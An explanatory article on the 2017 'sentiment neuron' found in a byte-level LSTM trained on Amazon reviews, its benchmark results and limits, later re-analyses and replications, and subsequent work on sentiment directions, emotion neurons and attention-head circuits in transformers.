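After the model had read film reviews from IMDB, a large dataset of full-length reviews, the unit's final values formed two humps, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones, with a clear gap between them. The researchers also coloured the text of six reviews according to the unit's value at each character. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" caused large shifts. (They picked the six at random from 100 reviews with especially high contrast, so ordinary reviews may look less tidy.)

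OpenAI's announcement describes a subtler case, from a review containing the phrase "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The unit's value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. A unit that reacted only to charged words would not have fallen the second time. The model may give a word its full weight only at the end of a phrase, since "lost" could still have turned into "lost none of its charm".

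Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of the *local* sentiment of a review. This can differ from the reviewer's overall attitude, because a happy customer may spend a paragraph complaining about the packaging. The unit's final value can still predict the overall verdict if reviewers tend to state their verdict near the end.

On IMDB, a single threshold on the unit's final value classified 92.30 per cent of reviews correctly, while a probe on all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent. Radford and colleagues concluded from this small gap that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

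The comparison measures only how much the other 4,095 units add once the probe already has the sentiment unit, and they would add little if they mostly duplicated it. To find out what the other units hold, a researcher has to remove the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest later did this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, and the probe's accuracy barely changed.

The unit's score of 92.30 per cent is not enough on its own to show that it captures more than word statistics. An older classifier that uses sequences of up to three words scored 91.87 per cent on the same reviews. Most long film reviews contain enough praise or abuse to be classified by word counts.

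The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews, was a harder test, designed to measure how well models combine the meanings of words. The probe on the full state scored 91.8 per cent on the two-way task of separating favourable from unfavourable sentences. The previous best, 90.2 per cent, came from a combination of 30 models. The new probe matched one earlier neural network with 11 labelled sentences and the 30-model combination with 232, whereas the earlier systems had used all 6,920. Compared with the IMDB result, I think this is better evidence that the model had learned something about sentiment beyond counting words, though the score comes from the whole state rather than from the one unit.

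### Where the representation stopped helping

The model did much less well outside short reviews. The table gives the results for the full state, next to the best competing result that Radford and colleagues list:

| Test | 2017 model | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, finer grades | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| Sentences from film reviews (MR) | 86.9% | 83.1% |
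| Sentences from product reviews (CR) | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ) | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Polarity of opinions (MPQA) | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Relatedness of two sentences (correlation with human ratings) | 0.792 | 0.868 |

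The large lead on CR needs a caveat because, as the researchers acknowledge, the CR sentences come from Amazon reviews and almost certainly overlap with the training text. The model may well have been trained on these sentences, though not on their sentiment labels.

The model's most interesting failure was on MPQA, where it scored almost five points below the best competitor. Like the review datasets, MPQA involves classifying opinions as positive or negative, so one might expect a model with a general representation of favourable and unfavourable attitudes to do better. The result is easier to explain if the model's representation was specific to the way people praise and criticise products.

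Another limit was that extra labels barely improved the probe. The researchers could test this on Yelp because its dataset of 598,000 reviews was far larger than the others. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and a ten-thousandfold increase in labels added little more than one percentage point. With every label in use, the probe reached 95.22 per cent. A plain linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common sequences of up to five words, and no language model, did slightly better, at 95.64 per cent.

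Radford and colleagues offer several explanations, starting with the training domain. Yelp reviewers write about hospitality, location and atmosphere. These rarely matter in product reviews, so learning about them would have done little to improve the model's predictions during training. The relatedness test is even further from the training data because its sentences describe images and videos, including one of a sea turtle hunting for fish.

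Document length may also have mattered, since the model reads byte by byte and its final state therefore tends to reflect the last few sentences rather than the whole document. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model probably has difficulty retaining information over hundreds or thousands of steps. Even a forget gate fixed at 0.999 would leave only 37 per cent of a unit's value after 1,000 bytes. Finally, a linear probe on a fixed representation can make only limited use of extra labels, whereas a network trained for the task can keep improving.

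The domain explanation complicates the claim that sentiment units are a general phenomenon. The researchers called it "unrealistic" to expect a model trained on romance and fantasy novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. By the same reasoning, a model trained on reviews offers little evidence about how models represent the feelings of characters in novels.

### Writing reviews with the unit fixed

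These results show that the unit tracks sentiment unusually well, but not whether it affects what the model writes. To test this, Radford and colleagues had the model generate reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. The other units could change freely, and the model picked each byte from its own predictions as usual.

The paper prints five samples for each setting of the unit, with nothing else in the network changed. With the unit at +1, the model generated praise for a hammock, some fitted trousers and a replacement cord, though one sample turned into a newsletter about someone called Dixie. With the unit at −1, it generated complaints about a blank package, a broken product and a cover that would not stay in place.

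This is an early example of steering. Unlike the accuracies, it shows that the model's choice of words depends on the unit, or on something the unit influences.

However, the evidence consists of ten samples rather than a measured success rate. The study does not report what share of a large batch had the intended sentiment, how the model writes when the unit is left alone, or what happens when a different unit is fixed instead. The samples still provide some evidence, nearly all of it from the five negative ones, because the training data contained over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. If an unaltered model wrote favourable reviews five times as often as unfavourable ones, it would produce five favourable samples in a row about 40 per cent of the time, and five unfavourable ones about once in 7,800 attempts.

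Those samples are also messier, since three of the five contain praise. One opens with "Great little item" and another with "great product but no seller", while a third says the cover fits well before turning to complaints. Radford and colleagues suggest that the excess of five-star reviews in the training data may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that unhappy customers often concede a good point, so a model fully set to write negative reviews should sometimes do the same. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing how much praise appears in the samples and in real one-star reviews.

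It is also unclear how large the change was compared with the unit's usual values. Wolfram's demonstration colours the unit's output on a scale from −0.1 to 0.1. If ordinary values are about that small, and the researchers fixed the output rather than the cell state, they pushed the unit to roughly ten times its usual range. The result would still show that the unit can control sentiment, but it would be weaker evidence of how much control the unit has when the model predicts ordinary text.

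### Why the model had such a unit

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model represented sentiment so neatly. Their main suggestion is that sentiment probably helps prediction a lot, because it is such an important part of a review. This is the informal version of the log-odds argument.

The researchers did not measure how much the sentiment unit improves the model's predictions. The study reports the loss of the complete model but not the loss with the unit disabled. The researchers could easily have run the model twice on the test data, which contained about 38 million bytes, once normally and once with the unit fixed at its average value. A higher loss in the second run on words that depend on the reviewer's attitude would have directly supported their explanation. The generation samples show that the unit changes the model's predictions. Without the test, it is only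 likely, given how training works, that these changes improve them.

The usefulness of sentiment would explain why the model tracks it, but not why it does so in a single unit. Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates may be the reason. An LSTM multiplies each number in its cell state by that number's own forget gate, so a unit that holds only sentiment can keep its value through a neutral passage while other units change with every letter. If sentiment were spread over a hundred units that also tracked spelling, the gates would have to preserve and overwrite the same numbers at once. Gating each number separately may therefore lead the network to store long-lasting information in individual units. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by training a network without such gates on the same reviews.

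Radford and colleagues also regard the unit as a scaled-up example of something already known. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the source code of the Linux operating system. One unit switched on inside quotation marks, and another was high at the start of each line and declined until the line ended. Others responded to comments in the code, the brackets after an "if", or the depth of indentation.

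The quotation unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training adjusted the weights only for dependencies up to 100 characters long. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that the network learned the rule on shorter quotations and then applied it to longer ones. They also found some forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, which a unit would need in order to hold its value for a long time.

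The benefit for prediction is easier to see in that work, because a model that doesn't track whether a quotation is open can't predict when the closing mark is likely. Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTMs with a model that used counts of character sequences and had access to only the previous 20 characters. The LSTMs did better overall, with an especially clear advantage on characters that depend on distant context.

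No character in the text marks where sentiment begins, as a quotation mark does for a quotation. A program of a few lines can work out from the characters alone whether a quotation is open, but nobody can write an equally short rule for whether a reviewer is pleased. Tracking sentiment is therefore closer to inference than tracking quotations is. In both cases, though, a unit named after the text that activates it may not do what the name suggests. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, found a unit that peaked at the ends of words, but its value had almost no correlation (0.08) with the probability the model gave to a following space.

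The model may have captured sentiment only because it was large enough. In a 2020 conversation on Lex Fridman's podcast, Sutskever recalled that a small network did not capture sentiment, and that a unit for it appeared when the team made the LSTM larger. He explained that as a network grows, it soon runs out of syntax to learn and starts learning meaning. This fits the earlier argument that a small model might never learn to estimate the reviewer's attitude. The 2017 study does not compare sentiment units across model sizes, so the claim rests on his recollection.

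The evidence that the phenomenon is general is also limited, because the study examines only one trained model in detail. In its announcement, OpenAI suggests testing whether a broader mix of training text would produce an equally informative representation. The researchers also published the trained weights with their *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, so anyone could remove the sentiment unit, or look for sentiment in the other 4,095, without a month of training.

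## Re-analyses and later searches for single neurons

Radford and colleagues concluded that one unit held almost all the sentiment information in their model, because a classifier that used only that unit did nearly as well as one that used all 4,096. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest checked this conclusion on the published weights. They trained the same kind of probe on four sets of reviews, with three different choices of input:

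| Units given to the probe | Film sentences (SST) | Film sentences (MR) | Product sentences (CR) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. The unit alone did about 3 points worse than the full state on the three sets of short texts, but only 0.8 points worse on IMDB. The 2017 comparison used IMDB, where this gap is smallest.

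Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a probe on each unit separately and found that a few others scored nearly as well as the sentiment unit. They also trained 1,000 probes, each on 100 randomly chosen units. Most of these did better on SST than the sentiment unit, which scored in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has a 2.4 per cent chance of including the sentiment unit, so nearly all of these probes worked without it.

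### How a unit can be sufficient but unnecessary

Suppose that a favourable text raises a unit's value by 1.2 on average and an unfavourable one lowers it by 1.2, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A threshold at zero then classifies 88.5 per cent of texts correctly, which is about the sentiment unit's score on SST. If 100 weaker units each shift by 0.12 with the same random variation, each alone classifies 54.8 per cent of texts correctly. But if their variation is independent, their sum shifts by 12 and has a standard deviation of 10. The ratio is again 1.2, so a threshold on the sum also classifies 88.5 per cent of texts correctly.

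With 400 feeble units, accuracy reaches 99.2 per cent, and adding the strong unit raises it only to 99.6. The strong unit is sufficient for a decent classifier, yet a classifier that has the other 400 hardly needs it. (The real probe levelled off near 92 per cent, so the real units probably repeat many of one another's mistakes.)

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the probe's inputs. The language model still used it at every byte to update all the other units. Their result shows that the rest of the state contains plenty of information about sentiment, but some of that information may have come from the sentiment unit. Neither they, the 2017 study, nor the replications described below measured the language model's loss with the unit disabled.

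### Adding a word at the end

The original classifier used the model's state after the last byte. Donnelly and Roegiest suspected that the end of a text had too much influence on that state, so they added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review and ran the probe on the full state again:

| Test set | Unaltered | "Wonderful" added | "Terrible" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.8% | 52.2% | 72.2% |
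| MR | 87.5% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| CR | 91.4% | 77.1% | 48.0% |
| IMDB, one word added | 92.3% | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| IMDB, ten words added | 92.3% | 50.3% | 53.2% |

One added word was enough to ruin the classification of single sentences, while IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, took around ten words. If the final state recorded only the latest word, one "Wonderful" should have changed the classification of a long review as easily as that of a short one. The final state seems more like a running total, in which a new word counts for less when a lot of evidence has already built up. However, each dataset had its own probe, so the IMDB probe may have relied on units that change less from word to word.

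Averaging the state over the whole text largely solved the problem. Accuracy on SST stayed at about 89 per cent with either word added, but on unaltered sentences it was 88.0 per cent, well below the accuracy of the final state.

In a May 2017 blog post, Chada examined how the sentiment unit responded to Yelp reviews. The unit's value usually changed most at the end of a sentence, often at the full stop. It did not reflect sarcasm, and it responded to praise for a rival restaurant as if it were praise for the one under review. Classifying a review as favourable whenever the unit's value was positive required no labelled training examples and was 93.67 per cent accurate, compared with 94.86 per cent for a probe trained on all the units.

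The misclassified texts are evidence in the debate about whether the model estimates an attitude or only associates words. Donnelly and Roegiest found that 30 to 40 per cent of them were misclassified with both the final state and the averaged state. Many of those they read had no plainly positive or negative words. One, for example, described a film as the result of putting Orwell, Kafka and George Lucas in a blender. A good estimate of the author's attitude should be most useful on such sentences, but the model often had none that a linear probe could find.

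### Training the model again

A single model might have acquired its sentiment unit by chance. At NVIDIA, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, trained the same 4,096-unit design on the same Amazon reviews. They used 128 graphics processors, which cut the training time from a month to about four hours. Their models reached similar losses and sentiment accuracies. A version with 8,192 units did better on both, with a loss of 1.038 bits per character and 93.8 per cent accuracy on SST.

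Their less successful runs are also informative. Puri and colleagues were trying to find out how fast they could train, and some of their settings worked badly. Each of these runs made one pass through the reviews:

| Loss (bits per character) | Accuracy on SST | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| 1.162 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| 1.218 | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 1.280 | 79.4% | 77.6% |
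| 1.380 | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.476 | 65.4% | 67.3% |

The models that were worse at predicting reviews were also worse at representing sentiment. One would expect this if a model learns spelling and grammar first and attitudes later. It is weak evidence that representing sentiment lowers the loss, because a badly trained network is likely to be worse at most things.

The study does not discuss individual units, but an early description of the NVIDIA team's code, *sentiment discovery*, does. On SST, an L1 probe that used 107 units scored 91.27 per cent, and the best unit alone scored 86.71 per cent. The best unit was number 1,285, whereas the sentiment unit in OpenAI's model is number 2,388 (counting from zero). The unit's activation rose with praise in some training runs and with complaint in others. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the model and got a strong unit with the opposite sign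 to OpenAI's. So models of this design reliably develop a sentiment unit, but its position and sign vary.

The NVIDIA team next moved from sentiment to emotions in *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (Kant, Puri and colleagues, 2018). They trained a multiplicative LSTM and a transformer on the Amazon reviews, then fine-tuned both (continued training all their weights) on about 7,000 tweets with emotion labels. They scored the results by F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that have the emotion with the share of tweets with the emotion that the model flags.

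| Emotion | Multiplicative LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.763 | 0.832 |
| Anger | 0.668 | 0.774 |
| Disgust | 0.691 | 0.765 |
| Fear | 0.535 | 0.735 |
| Sadness | 0.557 | 0.699 |
| Anticipation | 0.189 | 0.425 |
| Surprise | 0.103 | 0.373 |
| Trust | 0.000 | 0.247 |

The same two designs scored almost equally on the two-way sentiment task, at 90.4 and 90.9 per cent. The transformer's advantage appeared only when the task required telling several emotions apart, and its relative advantage was largest for the rarest emotions. Only about 5 per cent of the tweets were labelled "trust" or "surprise", and human raters often disagreed about the emotions.

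These scores show that training on reviews is a useful starting point for learning to classify emotions. They do not show that either model represented the eight emotions before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can create new representations and Kant and colleagues did not look for emotion units.

### Fixing the unit in 20,000 reviews

The 2017 study printed ten reviews that the model had written with its sentiment unit held at +1 or −1, but gave no success rate or comparison. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) reported both in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, which examined how easily an attacker could flood a shopping site with fake reviews. They had each model write 20 new reviews from each of 2,000 real ones, half from Amazon and half from Yelp. A separate classifier, about 96 per cent accurate on real reviews, then judged whether each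 fake had the same sentiment as the original.

| Model | Same sentiment, Amazon | Same sentiment, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative LSTM, unit left alone | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Multiplicative LSTM, unit fixed at +1 or −1 | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on reviews | 67.0% | 67.7% |

Fixing the unit's value improved the result by 7.5 points on Amazon, several times the reported standard errors of about 1 point, but made no clear difference on Yelp. Even the better result was far from full control. Almost three in ten fake reviews still had the wrong sentiment, more than the classifier's own errors can explain.

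Adelani and colleagues note that the LSTM wrote well about food and restaurants but tended to drift off topic on other subjects, and in one case turned a review of a shirt into an account of a restaurant meal. That might explain the high starting score on Yelp, but not why holding the unit at a fixed value didn't raise it. In a proper comparison, the unit looks more like one influence among several than the switch suggested by the ten samples from 2017. This fits the finding that many other units also carry sentiment.

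### Networks trained on sentiment labels

The test with added words suggested a running total, and other researchers found one in networks that they trained for sentiment directly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for fixed points, states that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no new information. Close to a fixed point h\*, a simple linear rule describes the network well:

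next state − h\* ≈ J × (current state − h\*) + B × (current word)

J and B are tables of numbers that describe how the network's next state depends on its old state and the new word. In certain directions, J just multiplies the distance from the fixed point by a number λ, called an eigenvalue. As with a forget gate, a change lasts a long time when λ is close to 1 and fades faster when λ is smaller.

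In the trained networks, the fixed points lay approximately along a line. Along this line, λ is close to 1, so the state's position neither decays nor drifts. A favourable word pushes the state one way, an unfavourable word pushes it the other way, and a neutral word leaves it roughly where it was. The position on the line is a running sum of the evidence, much like the log-odds L that an ideal predictor would keep. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the case of N categories, where the stable states form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories. Specifying a probability for each of N hidden states also takes N − 1 dimensions.

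Adding up the sentiment of each word would get "not good" wrong. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with an invented language in which "extremely" strengthened only the next word, while "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. The trained network again had a line of stable states, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. It also had directions in which changes faded, one in a single step after "extremely" and others more slowly, matching the longer effect of "not". A modifier briefly pushes the state off the line, which changes the effect of the next words. The state then returns to the line at a position that includes the strengthened or reversed sentiment of those words.

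In the invented language, "not a good film" is negative. A fixed window of four words would fail on many English phrases, such as "not what my sister and I would call good", so a network trained on real reviews needs a more flexible rule.

These networks learned from sentiment labels and had no other task, so it is not very surprising that they kept one number and let everything else fade. A model that predicts text also has to keep track of the spelling of the current word, the product and the grammar of the sentence. The line-attractor studies show that a recurrent network *can* accumulate sentiment along a line, but they don't show that predicting text leads it to do so. The line also doesn't have to coincide with a single unit.

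### Why one unit stood out

OpenAI, NVIDIA, and Donnelly and Roegiest all trained models in which one unit stood out for sentiment. If the 2017 model had stored sentiment along a random direction of length 1, a typical unit's weight would be about 1/64 and the largest of the 4,096 only about 0.06, so one unit would hardly stand out. Something must therefore favour individual units.

The LSTM's unit-by-unit gates are a plausible cause of the single sentiment unit. Two student projects at the University of Freiburg show that the multiplicative step is unnecessary. Denk (2018), in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, found a sentiment unit in an ordinary LSTM. Carvalho, in *concept neurons*, replicated the sentiment result, also in an ordinary LSTM, and found that some parts of speech could be read from one unit while others took several. Both networks had gates, so we can't tell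 from them whether the gates are responsible.

Denk also varied the training text. She trained on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews, and found no sentiment unit with the smallest set. Larger networks also did better. On a collection of 57,650 song lyrics, the model developed no unit for happy or sad mood. This does not show that sentiment units need a corpus full of opinions, because the lyrics collection was smaller than the smallest set of reviews, which had also produced no unit. In preliminary runs on lyrics, a probe on all the units reached only 62 per cent, so there was little information about mood to concentrate in a single unit. A fair test of whether the corpus must be full of opinions would keep the amount of text the same and replace the reviews with a mixture of novels, news and letters.

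The remaining possible explanation is the L1 probe, which favours solutions with few units. It certainly exaggerated how concentrated sentiment was, as the 1,000 random sets show. This kind of search also always returns a candidate. Denk's procedure, which picked the unit with the largest weight, returned unit 132 in a model that had no real sentiment unit. The same method gives similar results outside language. *BARTSmiles* (2022) applied an L1 probe to a transformer trained on molecules. On one property of drug molecules, the best single unit scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and seven units together scored 0.987.

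But the 2017 unit cannot be an artefact of the probe. If none of the 4,096 units carried information about sentiment, the best of them would classify only about 54 per cent of some 1,900 test sentences correctly by chance, whereas the sentiment unit classified 88.5 per cent correctly. The evidence best fits a model that had one unusually informative unit and also spread a good deal of the same information over hundreds of others. The gates may explain why one unit was so informative, and the L1 probe explains why the information in the others went unnoticed.

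### Single neurons in transformers

Later researchers used sparse probing, which limits a probe to k units and measures how its accuracy rises as k increases. If accuracy is already high at k = 1, a single unit could represent the concept, whereas a slow rise means the information is spread across units. The accuracy of NVIDIA's LSTM, for example, rose from 86.71 per cent with one unit to 91.27 per cent with 107.

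Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied sparse probing to transformers. Their cases include "context neurons", which respond to the kind of text the model is processing, and neurons in early layers that respond to several unrelated things. They examined the context neurons to see whether each responded to only one thing. This check is necessary because a neuron that perfectly separates two sets of texts in a probe's data may also respond to many things outside that data.

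By 2026, the term "emotion neuron" had a looser meaning than "sentiment neuron" had in 2017. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) traces the idea to Radford and colleagues but describes a set of neurons that respond selectively to specific emotions. It also reports that Lee and colleagues (2025) found such neurons in Meta's Llama models, distributed differently in models of different sizes. A set is much easier to find than a single unit, because among many thousands of neurons, some will respond more to angry texts than to other texts even if the model has no dedicated mechanism for anger. The selected neurons therefore need a causal test.

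Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, ran such a test on three models that take speech as input: Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They compared four ways of selecting neurons for an emotion, based on frequency, entropy, deviation from the mean, and contrast. These methods can select very different neurons. For example, one neuron might be active on 90 per cent of recordings of each emotion, and another on 70 per cent of angry recordings but only 10 per cent of sad, happy and fearful ones. Ranking by how often a neuron is active on angry speech would put the first on top, although its activity doesn't distinguish anger from the other emotions. Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over the emotions. It is 2 bits for the first neuron and about 1.36 for the second,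 so ranking by low entropy correctly selects the second.

When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons selected for one emotion, the models became worse mainly at recognising that emotion, and their recognition of the others stayed largely intact. Amplifying the same neurons pushed the models' answers towards that emotion. Unlike Donnelly and Roegiest, Zhao and colleagues intervened inside the model while it was running, so their result shows that the models use these neurons. Because the damage was mostly limited to one emotion, it is unlikely that switching the neurons off just harmed the models in general.

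However, the task was to name the emotion in a recording, and speech contains evidence that written text lacks, such as pitch and loudness. A model can need certain neurons to answer a question about anger without using them to predict what an angry person will say next.

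## Controlled interventions in small transformers: a sentiment direction and its circuit

The 2017 model has gates that act on each unit separately, which may be why sentiment was concentrated in one unit. A transformer's residual stream has no such gates, so Tigges and colleagues (2023; later version 2024) searched it for a sentiment direction. They then tested whether the model uses that direction and traced some of the attention heads involved. They studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, and several publicly available Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

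### Two templates

The researchers wrote most of their test texts from templates. The first is a film review:

*I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is*

The adjective and verb are drawn from a pool of 85 adjectives and 8 verbs, and are either both favourable ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both unfavourable ("horrible", "hated"). The researchers scored each prediction by subtracting the model's average logit for five unfavourable next words, such as "terrible", from its average logit for five favourable ones, such as "great".

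The second template is a story about two people. Carl hates parties and avoids them, while Jack loves parties and joins them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". The model succeeds if it gives "excited" a higher logit than "nervous". Because every story has one person of each kind, counting pleasant and unpleasant words is not enough, and the model has to connect each feeling with the right name. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this.

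### Five ways to find the direction

Every method starts from the residual stream at the adjective, which is a list of numbers **a** for each review. Write P for the set of favourable reviews and N for the unfavourable ones. The mean difference subtracts one average from the other, as in the earlier example with two units:

d = (1/|P|) × (sum of **a** over P) − (1/|N|) × (sum of **a** over N)

The logistic probe is the kind of classifier that Radford and colleagues used on the 2017 model. Its weights **w**, scaled to length 1, give the direction:

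d = **w** / ‖**w**‖

K-means and principal component analysis (PCA) use no labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the direction from one centre to the other, while PCA takes the direction in which the activations vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the only method that uses the model's predictions. It adjusts a direction until copying the activations' value along it from one review into another changes the predicted word as much as possible.

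Cosine similarity is 100 per cent for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the similarity between different methods' directions ranged from 72.6 per cent (K-means and DAS) to 99.1 per cent (the mean difference and the logistic probe). No method's direction had a similarity above 2.4 per cent with a random one. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the five methods give noisy approximations of the same direction. However, 72.6 per cent corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, and all five methods used the same adjectives. If the favourable adjectives differed from the unfavourable ones in some way besides sentiment, that difference would have shifted all five directions the same way.

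Ordinary text is a better test. The researchers projected tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, onto each direction and took the top and bottom 0.1 per cent. GPT-4 then labelled these tokens in context, and its labels matched the direction for 78 to 89 per cent of them, depending on the method. The researchers made only a cursory check of these labels. A wide band of neutral words lay between the extremes.

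The direction also worked for kinds of words that were not used to find it. In one test, K-means learned two clusters from adjectives and then classified adverbs in sentences about a traveller who walks somewhere happily or miserably. Its accuracy rose from 50 per cent, no better than chance, before GPT-2 small's first layer to 84.2 per cent after six layers. The model seems to start with something close to a list of positive and negative words and develop a more general representation in its middle layers. In the middle layers of Pythia-2.8b, a direction learned from English adjectives also gave sensible sentiment readings for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

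### Copying sentiment from one text into another

To find out whether the model uses the direction, the researchers paired texts of opposite sentiment and copied only the value along the direction from one into the other. They did this in Pythia-1.4b, on template reviews with new adjectives and on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The Treebank phrases appeared in a prompt that asked for the review's sentiment, and the researchers kept only phrases that the unaltered model classified correctly, which excluded 17 per cent. The table shows how often the patch reversed the prediction, at the best layer for each method:

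| Direction | Template reviews reversed | Treebank phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The percentages for the template reviews are all multiples of 1/22, so the test may have contained as few as 22 pairs, and the smaller gaps in that column mean little. The Treebank results are stronger evidence, because the researchers fitted none of these directions to the Treebank, yet each reversed at least 20 times as many predictions as a random direction did. A collection of separate associations between words would not obviously respond this way, since the researchers changed only one number per token and left all the words in place.

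The simpler methods probably do worse on the Treebank because they find a direction that separates favourable from unfavourable activations, while DAS finds the direction that later layers use. For example, a model might have two units, of which later layers use only unit 2. If favourable and unfavourable template reviews differ by (3, 4) on average, the mean difference gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), and DAS gives (0, 1). On the template reviews, patching along either direction changes unit 2 by the full 4. But Treebank phrases also differ in subject and style, so two of them might differ by (−3, 4). The component of that difference along (0.6, 0.8) is only 1.4, so patching along the mean-difference direction changes unit 2 by 0.8 × 1.4, or 1.12, while patching along the DAS direction still changes it by 4.

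Because DAS optimises for an effect on the output, it can produce an effect that the unaltered model never has. Suppose that unit 1 tracks sentiment but no later layer uses it, while unit 2 affects the prediction but normally stays at 0. Patching along a direction halfway between them would copy part of the sentiment signal from unit 1 into unit 2. This might reverse the prediction, even though the model ordinarily makes no use of sentiment in either unit. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit its training texts and push activations outside their normal range, and they kept the simpler methods as a check. It is safest to treat the simpler methods' 12 to 17 per cent as solid evidence of a causal role, and DAS's 53.5 per cent as a possible overestimate.

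They also let DAS choose a plane or a three-dimensional space instead of a single direction. The share of Treebank predictions reversed fell to 49.0 per cent with a plane and 39.4 per cent with a three-dimensional space. If sentiment in the two kinds of text depended on the same several directions, the extra dimensions should have helped. Instead, they seem to have let DAS fit peculiarities of the template. The test could not have detected a direction that matters in the Treebank but not in the template reviews.

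### Nine heads in GPT-2

Tigges and colleagues then worked backwards from GPT-2 small's prediction on the film template. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. It first identified heads that affect the prediction directly, and then heads that supply those heads with information. Lowering the threshold for a noticeable effect brought the total to nine. In the table, 7.1 means head 1 in layer 7:

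| Heads | Token where they write | Tokens they draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | second "movie" | adjective and verb |
| 8.5, 9.10 | final "is" | second "movie" |
| 9.2 | final "is" | adjective, verb and second "movie" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | final "is" | adjective and verb |

One example is a review that calls a film "horrible", says that the reviewer hated it, and then continues "This movie is". In layers 6 and 7, three heads at the second "movie" collect sentiment from "horrible" and "hated". The word "movie" is neutral, but its residual stream now carries negative sentiment. From layer 8 onwards, some heads at "is" read this sentiment from "movie", and others read it directly from "horrible" and "hated". Together, these heads raise the logits of words such as "terrible".

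In a text this short, the route through "movie" makes a small contribution. Patching head 7.1's output along this route shifted the logit difference by 7 per cent, and patching head 7.5's shifted it by 4 per cent. The same heads had no such effect at other tokens, which suggests that the model stores the summary at "movie" in particular.

To check the whole circuit, the researchers patched it at the adjective and the verb. Copying the complete activations reversed 97 per cent of predictions and shifted the logit difference by 75 per cent, where 100 per cent would match the opposite review. Copying only the value along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3 per cent of predictions and shifted the logit difference by 54.8 per cent. One direction out of 768 therefore accounted for about 73 per cent of the circuit's effect on the logit difference.

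### Commas, full stops and names

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at "great" cannot reflect what follows in "great, if you enjoy queueing". A comma or full stop comes after the phrase it closes, so its residual stream can hold the sentiment of the whole phrase. Tigges and colleagues found that the models store sentiment at such tokens, a pattern they call the summarization motif.

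This is clearest in the party stories. Information about Jack's feeling first moves from the phrase "Jack loves parties" to the comma after it. When Pythia-2.8b reaches the second "Jack", near the end of the story, a group of heads attends mainly to that comma and copies the information to "Jack" and to the next word, "feels". Later heads, working at the last token, attend to these two words and produce the prediction. Some heads do two of these jobs, because a later head can use what an earlier one has stored.

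To measure how much of this information passes through the commas, the researchers patched in values from a story with the two preferences reversed. They first froze the attention patterns so that the model could not attend less to the altered tokens. Patching both the phrases and their commas lowered the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the words lowered it by 38 per cent, and patching only the two commas lowered it by almost as much, 37 per cent.

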